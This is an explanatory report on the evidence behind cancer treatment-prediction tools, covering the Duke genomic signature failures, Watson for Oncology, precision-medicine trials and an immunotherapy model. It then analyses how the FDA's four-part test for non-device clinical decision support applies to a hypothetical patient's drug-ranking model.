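The Duke team reported testing the doxorubicin signature on 122 leukaemia patients, 23 sensitive to the drug and 99 resistant. The original source of the samples listed 94 as sensitive and 28 as resistant, which suggested that someone had swapped the labels. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and some were labelled both sensitive and resistant. The team replaced the file with a list of 95 samples, but it contained 15 duplicates, six of them with contradictory labels.

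The cisplatin signature had a different fault. Of the 45 entries in its gene list, 41 were off by one row, so each named the neighbour of the gene the software had picked. The other four included ERCC1 and ERCC4, the DNA-repair genes that the Duke paper had cited as evidence that the signature made biological sense. The software did not select any of these four, and the arrays used in the experiment did not measure two of them.

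For pemetrexed, the sensitive and resistant labels were reversed. If the signature had otherwise worked, a doctor following it would have given the drug to the patients least likely to benefit. In the European validation, the best single-drug result reportedly scored 0.943, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348 when they tried to reproduce it. When they applied the whole approach without the errors, their predictions were no better than chance. Of the errors they found across these papers, they wrote that "the most common errors are simple".

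By then Duke was running three trials that used the signatures to guide treatment. The enrolment figures come from the Institute of Medicine committee and are for July 2010.

| Patients | Signatures used | Enrolled / planned | Trial terminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early breast cancer, before surgery | Doxorubicin and docetaxel | 56 / 270 | November 2010 |
| Advanced lung cancer | Cisplatin | 47 / 80 | November 2010 |
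| Early lung cancer, after surgery | Pemetrexed and vinorelbine | 24 / 117 | February 2011 |

The Duke team had skipped validation steps as well as made errors. The committee found no reported attempt to validate the cisplatin signature on lung tumours before the lung cancer trial began. The pemetrexed signature had apparently been validated only once, on 17 lung cancer cell lines. Five months after the trial using that signature opened, Potti wrote in a March 2008 grant application that using it to sort patients was "a little bit premature".

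Stopping the trials took more than a year. In September 2009 the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the US government's cancer research agency, rejected a separate proposal to use six of the signatures and asked Duke about its own trials. Duke suspended the trials in October and commissioned a review from two outside statisticians. In November, Baggerly sent Duke officials a report showing that all the samples in a newly posted validation set were mislabelled. University leaders withheld the report from the reviewers for fear of biasing them.

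The reviewers could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to replicate the findings. They still concluded that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed", and Duke restarted the trials in February 2010. The reviewers had also agreed with Nevins and Potti that no trial was using the pemetrexed signature, although one trial was using it.

NCI then asked for the data and code behind the cisplatin signature and could not reproduce the results. In July 2010 more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists wrote to NCI's director, and Duke suspended the trials again. A Duke statistician later traced the original drug measurements and found that they differed from those the team had given NCI. With the correct measurements, the predictions were no longer associated with response.

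The federal Office of Research Integrity concluded that some of the errors were deliberate. Among other findings, it determined that Potti had reversed the responder status of 24 of 133 subjects in one dataset and changed drug-sensitivity values in the data sent to NCI, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015). Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings. By then he had left Duke, and the affair had led to more than ten retractions and several settled lawsuits, according to Retraction Watch's *It's official* (2015).

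A doctor who received the word "sensitive" for one patient could not tell that the label was reversed. Only someone with the raw data, the code and enough time could find the error, and the Institute of Medicine committee thought the outside reviewers would have needed four to six weeks of intensive work. Duke's ethics board had considered the risk low because the tests only chose among standard treatments. Mrs Dunne's three options are also standard treatments, but a patient steered to a less effective one still loses time.

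The committee's seven recommendations try to move the checking to people who can do it. Developers should:

- confirm the model on independent samples, if possible without knowing the patients' outcomes;
- make the data, code and full computational procedure available to others;
- validate the locked test in a certified clinical laboratory before it directs anyone's treatment;
- consult the FDA early, and leave the test unchanged during a trial unless they amend the protocol.

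The committee recommended that universities give statisticians equal standing as investigators and name an official to handle serious criticism. It also recommended that funders pay for independent confirmation, which they had generally regarded as unoriginal work, that the FDA clarify its rules, and that journals require data and code. The committee believed these measures would have prevented the problems at Duke. They would probably have exposed the shifted rows and swapped labels early. Altered source data are harder to catch, because rerunning the code on false measurements reproduces the false result.

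### Watson for Oncology and agreement with experts

IBM's Watson for Oncology used a patient's details to sort treatment options into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Its training relied heavily on the opinions of specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In 2018 the news site STAT described internal IBM slides about the software, and KFF Health News reprinted the opening of the story in *Supercomputer Watson gave erroneous and unsafe cancer treatment advice for patients*. According to the slides, IBM and hospital staff had trained the software on a small number of invented patients, and its recommendations reflected the views of a few specialists for each cancer type. IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

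Advisory Board (2018) reported Memorial Sloan Kettering's reply that it believed the unsafe recommendations came from system testing and had not gone to patients. The hospital added that it had first used real patients' data and that IBM later chose synthetic cases. IBM disputed STAT's account and told Fortune (2018) that 230 hospitals were using its oncology and genomics products. Fortune also reported that no patients had been harmed. The documents show that the software could produce dangerous advice, but not how often it did so in practice.

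Most published evaluations of Watson measured concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendations matched those of doctors. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement with a specialist team at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, across 250 patients. Agreement was lower for some groups, such as patients with stage II rectal cancer (72%).

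Measured agreement between Watson for Oncology and doctors depends heavily on how a study defines agreement. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match if the medical team's choice was in either of Watson's top two categories. Software that lists several acceptable treatments will often include the one the doctors chose. A Dutch protocol, *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, rejected simple agreement as inadequate and proposed comparing Watson's rating of every treatment option with the national guideline, using a scale from −2 to +2.

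Even a strict measure of concordance is weak evidence of benefit. Where Watson and the team agreed, Watson did not change the treatment. It could have improved care only in the other 9% of the Shanghai cases, about 22 patients, and then only if Watson was right and the team was wrong. Concordance counts all of those cases against Watson, even any in which Watson was right. A program that always named the usual treatment for the patient's stage could also score highly, much as the drug average does in laboratory benchmarks.

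*Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) checked Watson's recommendations against the treatments chosen at a hospital in Thailand. Several of its authors worked for IBM. A doctor's choice may reflect cost, other illnesses or the patient's wishes, so a mismatch need not be an error by the doctor or the software. None of these designs can show whether patients live longer when doctors consult the software.

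### Trials that matched patients to drugs

Le Tourneau and colleagues reported the French SHIVA trial, which compared patient outcomes, in the 2015 paper *Molecularly targeted therapy based on tumour molecular profiling versus conventional therapy for advanced cancer (SHIVA)*. The trial tested fixed rules that linked particular tumour alterations to particular drugs, without machine learning. The investigators profiled tumours from 741 patients whose standard treatments had failed, and found a match to one of ten available regimens for 293 (40%). They then randomly assigned 195 patients to either the matched drug, used outside its approved indication, or a treatment of the doctor's choice.

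| | Matched drug (99 patients) | Doctor's choice (96 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median progression-free survival | 2.3 months | 2.0 months |
| Severe side effects | 43% | 35% |

The hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.19), so the trial gave no good evidence that matching helped. It tested only those particular rules and drugs in 2015. Many of the matches rested on weak evidence, such as results in other cancers, and would have ranked low on a scale like ESCAT. Better rules might do better, but having a plausible biological reason for each match was not enough in this trial.

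*Functional Precision Medicine Provides Clinical Benefit in Advanced Aggressive Hematologic Cancers and Identifies Exceptional Responders* (Kornauth and colleagues, 2022) describes the Austrian EXALT study, which enrolled 143 patients with advanced blood cancers. The researchers exposed cells from each patient to a range of drugs and used automated microscopy to see which drugs killed the cancer cells. Doctors treated 56 of the patients (39%) according to the results. In 30 of those 56 (54%), the cancer stayed under control at least 1.3 times as long as it had on the patient's previous treatment. Twelve had responses lasting three times longer than expected for their disease.

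These findings are encouraging and show that a laboratory can return useful results quickly enough for some very ill patients. But EXALT had no randomised comparison group. Each patient's previous treatment served as the control, and it was often easy to beat. If the last drug failed after two months, a new one had to control the cancer for only 2.6 months to count as a success. The 56 treated patients may also have differed from the 87 who did not receive treatment based on the results, for instance by being well enough to wait for them. The 30 successes were 21% of all patients enrolled.

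SHIVA and EXALT are hard to compare directly because they studied different cancers and drugs and used different outcome measures. EXALT's results are more hopeful, but its design is weaker than SHIVA's. A board that wanted to use cell testing for Mrs Dunne would also have to consider that EXALT covered only blood cancers.

### Predicting immunotherapy outcomes in lung cancer

In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, published in *Nature Medicine* in September 2026, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues collected records of 2,396 patients with advanced lung cancer who had received immunotherapy, alone or with chemotherapy, at six centres in Europe, Israel and the United States. They built their main models on 1,550 patients from five of the centres, tested them on another 274 from the same five, and used 251 patients from Chicago for external validation. They also ran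 an experiment with doctors.

The simplest models used only clinical facts and blood tests, such as general fitness, the sites of metastases and white-cell ratios. Their scores below use the same scale as before, where 0.5 is chance. "Disease control" means the cancer shrank or stayed stable.

| Outcome | Conventional model: test patients | Conventional model: Chicago | Deep learning: test patients | Deep learning: Chicago |
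|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at 6 months | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Alive at 24 months | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Disease control | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

In the test patients, the models clearly outperformed PD-L1, the protein marker doctors currently use to guide immunotherapy. PD-L1 scored 0.53 for survival at 24 months. In Chicago most scores fell, and the conventional model's 0.55 for disease control was statistically compatible with chance. Prelaj and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the populations. Median survival was 22.2 months in Chicago and 12.4 months in the training group. The explanation is reasonable, but patients at a hospital considering buying such a tool may differ from the training group just as much.

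Adding scans and pathology slides raised the score for predicting 24-month survival to 0.88 in patients receiving immunotherapy as their first treatment for metastatic disease. That score comes from cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train a model on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. The improvement was not consistent in the test patients or in Chicago. UChicago Medicine's *AI tool successfully predicts outcomes of immunotherapy in lung cancer* (2026), a press account from one of the centres, reports the 0.88 alongside the clinical model's 0.77 but does not mention this inconsistency.

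All the patients in the main analysis had received immunotherapy, so the models might be prognostic, meaning that they predict outcomes whatever the treatment. To check this, Prelaj and colleagues tested the conventional models on patients who had received other treatments. The scores for tumour response were poor, between 0.50 and 0.58, which they take as a sign that the models capture something specific to immunotherapy. But in patients on first-line chemotherapy, the model still scored 0.72 for survival at six months. Prelaj and colleagues suggest that later immunotherapy may have affected survival in this group. A simpler explanation is that fit patients without liver metastases tend to live longer on either treatment. Comparing separate groups of patients can't settle the question the way a randomised trial could.

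Twenty physicians, half of them lung cancer specialists, then assessed ten patients each, first alone and then with the conventional model's prediction and an explanation of it. With the model, they identified 87% of the patients who achieved disease control, up from 72%, and their overall accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. But 65 of the 100 patients achieved disease control, so predicting it for every patient would also have been 65% accurate. The published figures imply that, even with the model, the physicians identified only about one in four of the patients whose cancer progressed.

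The specialists followed 72.2% of the model's wrong suggestions, and the non-specialists followed 63.6%. The physicians saw each case twice, so the second look may account for some of the improvement in their predictions. They predicted outcomes rather than choosing treatments, so the study could not show whether patients would have received better care. Prelaj and colleagues are now testing the system prospectively in more than 2,000 patients.

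Researchers have recently tried to estimate the benefit of switching treatment without running a new trial. *Machine learning driven strategies for adapting immunotherapy* presents A-STEP, a model that recommended a different treatment for over half of the lung cancer patients studied. In a simulation on an outside group, patients whose actual treatment matched the model's recommendation had about a 40% lower rate of progression or death over two years. However, doctors had chosen those treatments for their own reasons, which may also have affected how the patients fared.

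### The case for giving a prediction more weight

ArteraAI's prostate cancer test provides some of the best evidence for acting on a model's prediction. The test uses scanned biopsy slides and clinical data to predict which men having radiotherapy will benefit from added hormone therapy. Spratt and colleagues reported it in 2023 in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, using data from 5,727 patients in five randomised trials. They locked the model before validating it on 1,594 men from the NRG/RTOG 9408 trial, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy alone or with four months of hormone therapy. The median follow-up was 14.9 years.

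| Model's prediction | Men | Hazard ratio for distant metastasis with hormone therapy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will benefit | 543 (34%) | 0.34 | 0.19 to 0.63 |
| Will not benefit | 1,051 (66%) | 0.92 | 0.59 to 1.43 |

Hormone therapy cut the rate of metastasis by about two-thirds in the men the model selected and had no clear effect in the others. This difference in effect was statistically significant (interaction p = 0.01), as it should be for a predictive biomarker. Since hormone therapy can cause hot flushes, bone loss and sexual problems, a test that identifies men who can skip it would be valuable.

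If a locked model has passed such a test, a doctor's hunch is a weak reason to override it. Unaided judgement is a poor standard in any case, since the physicians in the lung cancer study were right 57% of the time on their own. An override is easier to defend when the doctor has information the model didn't use, such as a patient's serious heart condition or strong wish to avoid a side effect. On this view, doctors should focus on what the score leaves out and on whether the patient resembles those in the validation trial, rather than try to guess the score again.

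That argument is persuasive for the decision Spratt and colleagues studied but weakens quickly outside it. NRG/RTOG 9408 recruited men between 1994 and 2001, and radiotherapy has changed since. For men in the "will not benefit" group, hormone therapy could still reduce metastasis by up to 41% within the margin of error, so leaving it out carries some risk. The reanalysis also could not test how doctors and patients use the result. Some might ignore it, and others might apply it to men unlike those in the trial. A randomised trial of care with and without the test would also measure those effects.

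Other slide-based tests have less supporting evidence. In the phase III TROPION-Lung01 trial, lung cancer patients with a particular computer-measured pattern of the protein TROP2 did better on datopotamab deruxtecan than on docetaxel. ASCO AI in Oncology's *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (2026) quotes the oncologist Mihaela Aldea as saying that before using any such test, "we need to make sure that the patient is similar to the population" behind it. Aldea considered the TROP2 measure truly predictive but noted that no prospective validation had yet appeared. As of October 2026, no AI tool had been approved to determine treatment in lung cancer. Researchers have also tested Path-IO, which uses slides to predict response to immunotherapy, on data that include a phase III trial. The ASCO Post's *Deep learning pathomics platform may help predict response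 to immunotherapy* notes that the study was retrospective, and the tool's developers still describe what it could do "if validated".

Stored trial samples, which were used to test ArteraAI's model, could test only part of Mrs Dunne's. Samples from FRESCO-2 might show whether its fruquintinib score identifies patients who gain more from that drug than from placebo, and samples from CORRECT could do the same for regorafenib. Neither trial could show which of the two drugs suits her better, and no existing trial has compared all three of her options. To test the ranking, researchers would have to recruit patients in her position, give the board the ranking for a randomly chosen half of them, and compare survival, side effects and quality of life between the two groups.

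## The four-part US test for unregulated decision support

No randomised trial has tested Mrs Dunne's ranking. Whether a US developer could still sell the ranking software depends first on whether it is legally a medical device. The FDA regulates devices and can require evidence before one reaches patients. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA calls this software non-device clinical decision support (CDS), and a developer can sell it without first submitting evidence to the agency.

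### The statute

The exclusion is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is available on govinfo, the US government's site for official publications. The FDA divides the provision into four criteria, and software has to meet all of them:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on a sample such as blood or tissue), or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system".
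2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

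The criteria concern what the developer intends the software to do, so non-device CDS does not become a device just because an oncologist accepts every recommendation without reading the explanation.

Congress also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to regulate a type of software as a device even if it passes the test. To do so, the Secretary must issue an order after finding that the software's use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Before issuing the order, the Secretary must publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for public comment. One factor in the finding is whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the recommendation. The exclusion also does not cover software that meets the legal criteria for class III, the highest-risk class of device.

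The test applies to each function of a product separately. If a program combined an exempt search of treatment guidelines with a regulated ranking, the FDA would regulate only the ranking, although it could consider how the search affected the ranking. A separate exclusion covers software that only stores or displays laboratory results. A program that displayed Mrs Dunne's sequencing report could qualify for that exclusion, but not if it also interpreted the report.

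### How the FDA reads the first three criteria

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current interpretation of the four-part test. The agency issued this guidance on January 6 and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on January 29. The guidance does not bind developers, who may use another approach if it satisfies the statute.

Under criterion 1, medical images include pathology images as well as scans. The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal, such as a heartbeat trace. It counts genetic sequences as patterns because a sequencing machine detects a fluorescent signal from tagged DNA and software converts that signal into a sequence. The variant file made from the sequence is also a pattern. Software that interprets the clinical meaning of an image, signal or pattern fails the criterion.

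Criterion 2 concerns medical information, meaning the kind of information professionals use in a patient's care and can discuss with each other. Examples are a blood pressure reading, a potassium level and a radiologist's written report. A single glucose result is medical information, but frequent readings from a continuous monitor form a pattern.

Under criterion 3, the software may offer a list of treatments, including a ranked one, as long as the developer does not intend it to replace or direct the professional's judgement. Software fails this criterion if it gives a specific treatment directive or makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers. An app that showed Mrs Dunne the ranking directly would therefore be a device.

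The FDA's examples related to cancer show where these distinctions lead. The examples in the first three rows also have to meet criterion 4.

| What the software uses | What it provides | Device? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and a biopsy result confirmed by a pathologist | A list of approved chemotherapy drugs for that cancer | No |
| The result of an FDA-authorised EGFR test, entered by a professional, for a patient with non-small cell lung cancer | Approved drugs indicated for use with that test | No |
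| Family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 status from the medical record | A suggestion to consider more frequent mammograms or an added ultrasound | No |
| Diagnosis, demographics and a database of clinical studies | A ranked list of approved chemotherapy drugs | No, if the professional can see the studies and the basis of the ranking |
| A variant file from a sequencing machine | Recommended approved treatments | Yes, because it analyses a pattern |
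| Digital pathology slides | Cell counts that identify patients with low white-cell counts | Yes, because it analyses a medical image |
| Medical record, including mammogram findings | Follow-up options after a mammogram | Yes, if the professional can't see which inputs and variables mattered |

### What criterion 4 asks developers to disclose

The FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information, in the software or its labelling:

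- **Purpose:** the intended use, the professionals who should use the software and the patients it is for.
- **Inputs:** the information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have.
- **Development and validation:** a plain-language summary of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. Professionals should be able to judge whether the data represent their own patients, whether the developer validated the software on independent data, and for which groups its performance is untested or variable.
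- **The individual patient:** relevant facts about this patient and anything uncertain, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

These recommendations apply no matter how complex the software is, even if the algorithm is proprietary. The FDA also wants developers to put the most useful information first and avoid overwhelming the reader. Some developers may need to test the explanation with users to see whether it works.

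Two nearly identical examples show that disclosure can determine whether a program counts as a device. Both programs search a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics, then rank approved drugs, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is not a device because it provides the full study reports, a short account of each study's strength, the basis of the ranking, the studies that best match the patient and the warnings on the drug labels. The depression program does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies or the warnings, so it is a device.

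The mammogram program in the last row of the table is closer to machine learning. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and published summary results. The FDA found this insufficient because professionals could not tell which information from the record the program used, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

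The FDA also considers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice, or to miss a necessary step because the software did not suggest it. The FDA argues that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when doctors have too little time to consider other information. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, such as an alarm for stroke or sepsis, fails criterion 4 no matter how much the developer discloses.

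The choice of a cancer drug is usually less urgent. In its chemotherapy example, the FDA calls the use not time-critical and expects the professional to have enough time and training to assess the studies, but Mrs Dunne's board had four minutes. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The FDA's examples suggest that the term refers to the patient's medical situation, so a crowded agenda probably would not make the software a device, even if it prevented a proper review.

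Disclosure also does not guarantee good judgement. The specialists in the lung cancer experiment by Prelaj and colleagues had explanations too and still followed most of the model's wrong suggestions. Criterion 4 requires that a professional be able to review the basis of a recommendation, but it does not require evidence that such review catches errors.

### Applying the test to Mrs Dunne's model

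Mrs Dunne's model uses her tumour's mutations and gene activity to rank three treatments. If it reads the mutations from a variant file, it fails criterion 1 under the FDA's example.

The guidance has no example of a model that uses gene activity, but such a model would probably fail on that input too. Laboratories often measure gene activity by sequencing RNA, which produces thousands of measurements from the same kind of machine. That fits the FDA's description of a pattern. Some older methods measure the brightness of spots on a chip, which resembles the light-based response that the FDA treats as a signal from a diagnostic test.

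The guidance does not discuss predicting drug response from slides either, but the inference is stronger here because the FDA explicitly includes pathology images in criterion 1, and a model such as ENLIGHT-DeepPT has to analyse the slide to make a prediction. Software that measures organoids from photographs would probably fail criterion 1 for the same reason if the laboratory took the photographs to guide a patient's treatment.

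The FDA says that software using a variant file also fails criterion 2, and software using gene-activity data probably would too. Even if the agency accepted gene-activity data as medical information, the developer would need well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines or peer-reviewed studies, to show that the data were relevant to Mrs Dunne's care. That would be difficult for a new score based on thousands of genes.

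The model does better on criterion 3, because the FDA accepts ranked lists and all three treatments are reasonable options for her. Whether the percentages meet the criterion is less clear, since the guidance does not specify how to treat a probability of response to a drug. If the developer removed the ranking and displayed only "fruquintinib, 48%", the figure would only inform the oncologist. But under the FDA's reading, it could be harder to exempt than the full list, because it looks more like a specific treatment output.

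In the form shown to the board, the model would fail criterion 4, because nobody present knew the basis of the ranking or how the developer had tested it. The developer could supply much of this information. Machine learning does not in itself disqualify a model, because the FDA lists it among the methods a developer might describe. But the agency also wants recommendations to depend on information that the intended user can understand independently, and few oncologists could interpret the combined activity of thousands of genes.

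Software that fails any one of the four criteria is not exempt, so the model is almost certainly a device. Better explanations would help the board but could not make the model exempt, because they would not change its inputs.

### The same mutation, typed or read from a file

Suppose a patient with lung cancer has an EGFR mutation, and two programs use the same table to match the mutation to approved drugs. The oncologist types the result of an FDA-authorised test into the first program, while the second reads the mutation from a variant file. Both programs list the same drugs, but only the second is a device.

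There is a reasonable argument for treating software that looks up drugs for an identified mutation differently from software that reads a variant file. In the FDA's EGFR example, an authorised test has already identified the mutation, the patient has the condition for which the test was validated, and the drugs are indicated for use with that test, so the program only has to look up the answer. A variant file can contain thousands of differences from the reference sequence, most of them harmless, and the software may have to decide which ones matter. If it decides wrongly, the patient could get the wrong drug, and the oncologist might have no practical way to find the mistake.

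However, the FDA's variant-file example makes no exception for a program that looks only for one well-known mutation. Reading the file also avoids typing errors, so an unregulated program that relies on typed results could be less reliable than a regulated one that reads the file.

In the BRCA1 example, the software takes the patient's status from the medical record without anyone typing it in, and the FDA still treats it as non-device CDS. Typing seems to matter less than whether the software receives a finding that a laboratory has already reported or a dataset that it has to interpret. The FDA makes a similar distinction in radiology, where software may use the radiologist's written findings but not the scan itself.

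The outcome is less clear when a laboratory reports dozens of mutations from a large panel. Each is a reported finding, but together they look more like the contents of a variant file, and the guidance sets no number at which findings become a pattern. The question hardly arises for most drug-response models, because they use the activity of thousands of genes, which nobody would type in by hand. A developer could have one program calculate a score and another accept that score as a typed result, but the first program would still be analysing the gene data and would have to pass the test.

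### What changed from 2022

The 2026 guidance replaced a stricter version from September 2022. Despite its title, Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) is a transcript of the 2022 version, so readers can compare the two directly.

| Issue | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
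| Risk scores and probabilities of disease | Fail criterion 3 | The FDA deleted this statement and included some risk scores among the products it does not intend to regulate |
| Medical information | Information that professionals normally discuss | Other information can qualify if accepted sources support its relevance |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | The FDA explains the restriction under criterion 4, although some examples still cite both |
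| Explanation of the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, with detail suited to the user |
| Variant files | A pattern | A pattern |

The policy on single recommendations is a form of enforcement discretion, in which the FDA chooses not to enforce rules that legally apply. The software remains a device, and the agency can change the policy. The policy covers, for example, a program that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Covington points out that the FDA does not explain how developers should decide that only one option is "clinically appropriate".

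Enforcement discretion would not help the developer of Mrs Dunne's model, because Mrs Dunne has three reasonable options and the model already fails criterion 1. The FDA also explicitly excludes some genetic models from this discretion. It would not enforce device rules against a program that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the program also used genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation.

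In 2022 the FDA argued that doctors were more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices* notes that the agency has since removed this concern from its discussion of automation bias. Distinguishing between one answer and a list was never a complete safeguard, since a hurried board can accept the top item in a ranking just as easily. But the FDA did not explain why the risk it described in 2022 no longer justified the same treatment.

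Law firms have generally described the changes as modest. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental, and Covington sees no fundamental move towards deregulation. The FDA had presented the guidance as focused on AI, but the document mentions AI and machine learning as possible methods without explaining how a product that uses them could meet the four criteria. Covington goes further and says the guidance does not address AI.

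### Whether the FDA has read the law too strictly or too loosely

Opposition to the 2022 guidance began within months, and in February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition petitioned the FDA to withdraw it. The coalition's stakeholders include software developers, patient groups, clinical societies, health care providers and insurers (Healthcare IT News, *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*). The coalition argued that the FDA was trying to regulate the practice of medicine (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*). It reasoned that if software is transparent enough for doctors to reach their own conclusions, their errors are a matter for the state boards that oversee doctors.

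The coalition wanted the FDA to allow single recommendations and to stop automatically treating software as a device just because it supports time-critical decisions. However, MedTech Dive reported that Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, and Mayo Clinic, which was developing heart algorithms, found the guidance's clarity helpful. McCarty (2023) reported in *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal* that a second petition followed in July 2023 from Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, who argued that the guidance disregarded the First Amendment.

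Senator Bill Cassidy made a similar complaint in a letter published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024), on which he was the senior minority-party member. He accused the FDA of ignoring Congress and expanding its authority without showing that the software was reasonably likely to cause serious harm. He also asked what evidence the agency had reviewed on automation bias and whether it had any reports of harm to patients.

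The critics have a good case on single recommendations. The statute uses the plural "recommendations", but it doesn't require software to offer a list each time, and a doctor can review the reasons for one recommendation as easily as for three. Their case on time pressure is weaker, because criterion 4 requires that a doctor be able to review the basis of the advice, which is impossible without enough time. The FDA has moved most of its discussion of time pressure to criterion 4, the part of the law that best supports the restriction.

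Cassidy's point about serious harm is also less decisive than it sounds, because the government needs to make that finding only when it wants to regulate software that meets all four criteria. Software that fails one is not excluded from regulation, so no finding is needed. The disagreement is therefore about what the criteria mean. For Mrs Dunne's model, the important question is whether a variant file is a "pattern" under criterion 1, a reading that the FDA left unchanged in 2026.

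Others worry that the FDA has now gone too far the other way. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, write that the agency relaxed key device requirements and that safety research must keep pace with the use of AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, think the FDA was at times too conservative in overseeing low-risk software. But they question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores without proper validation could harm patients. They also note that the FDA made the changes without asking for public comment.

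In August 2026, the FDA sought comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Health care providers have since urged the agency to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026). In 2023, the coalition had placed responsibility for errors made with transparent software on the doctor. The two positions concern different kinds of products, but both depend on how much a doctor can realistically check.

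For cancer treatment, the looser rules matter most for tools simpler than Mrs Dunne's model. A developer could build a program that takes her diagnosis and demographics and ranks her three options by median survival in their main trials, which would put trifluridine/tipiracil with bevacizumab first. If the program provided the full trial reports, explained the ranking, identified the best-matching studies and listed the drug warnings, it would closely resemble the FDA's chemotherapy example and would probably not be a device. The ranking would still be unsound, because survival figures from separate trials don't show which treatment is best. An oncologist with time to read the reports could notice this and see that the top choice was a poor fit for Mrs Dunne's medical history.

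## US rules for software and tests outside the exemption

Mrs Dunne's model reads a variant file, so a US developer could not sell it as exempt software. A model like hers can still reach an oncologist in three ways: the FDA can authorise it as a device in its own right, the FDA can authorise it as a companion diagnostic for a particular drug, or a laboratory can use it in a test that it designs and runs itself, usually without any FDA review. Different people check the result in each case, though the oncologist may see the same percentage.

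### Authorisation as a device

The FDA puts devices into three classes. Class I devices must meet only general requirements, such as registration and labelling. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements for one type of device. Class III devices require premarket approval, the most demanding review. A new type of device starts in class III automatically, but its developer can ask for a lower class through the De Novo procedure. Later products of the same type can then use the shorter 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

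Artera used the De Novo procedure for ArteraAI Prostate, software that analyses scanned biopsy slides. The FDA (2025) placed it in class II on July 31, 2025, about eight months after receiving the request. The software is for men aged 55 or older with untreated prostate cancer that has not spread. It estimates each man's 10-year risks of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer, and its stated purpose is to "assist physicians with prognostic risk-based decisions along with other clinicopathological factors".

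The FDA therefore authorised the prognosis but not the prediction of which men benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiotherapy, for which Artera has strong trial evidence. Artera sells that prediction as a separate product with almost the same name, the ArteraAI Prostate Test, which it runs in its own laboratory. When it announced the authorisation, Artera described itself as a developer of "prognostic and predictive cancer tests". A hurried reader could easily conclude that the FDA had reviewed both claims.

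Under the special controls, the labelling has to explain the software's inputs and outputs, who should use it and what training they need. It also has to state that:

- users should combine the result with a complete standard-of-care evaluation;
- the software may fail or perform less well in certain situations, such as with poor images or in some groups of patients;
- only the intended types of user should interpret the result.

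The developer must describe the software's training data, show that repeated runs give consistent results, and validate the software on patients whose data were not used to develop it. Those patients must represent the intended population, and the developer must report results for relevant subgroups.

These controls give a doctor much of what Mrs Dunne's board lacked, but they barely cover how doctors use the result. The FDA lists misinterpretation by the user as a health risk and relies on labelling and validation to reduce it. It does not explicitly require a study of whether doctors notice a wrong score.

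Using a score "along with other factors" can also be difficult because the score may already include some of them. The FDA uses the same phrase for ArteraAI Breast, which requires the physician to enter the patient's age, tumour size and lymph-node status. An oncologist who sees a high risk score and judges the risk to be even higher because the tumour is large has counted tumour size twice.

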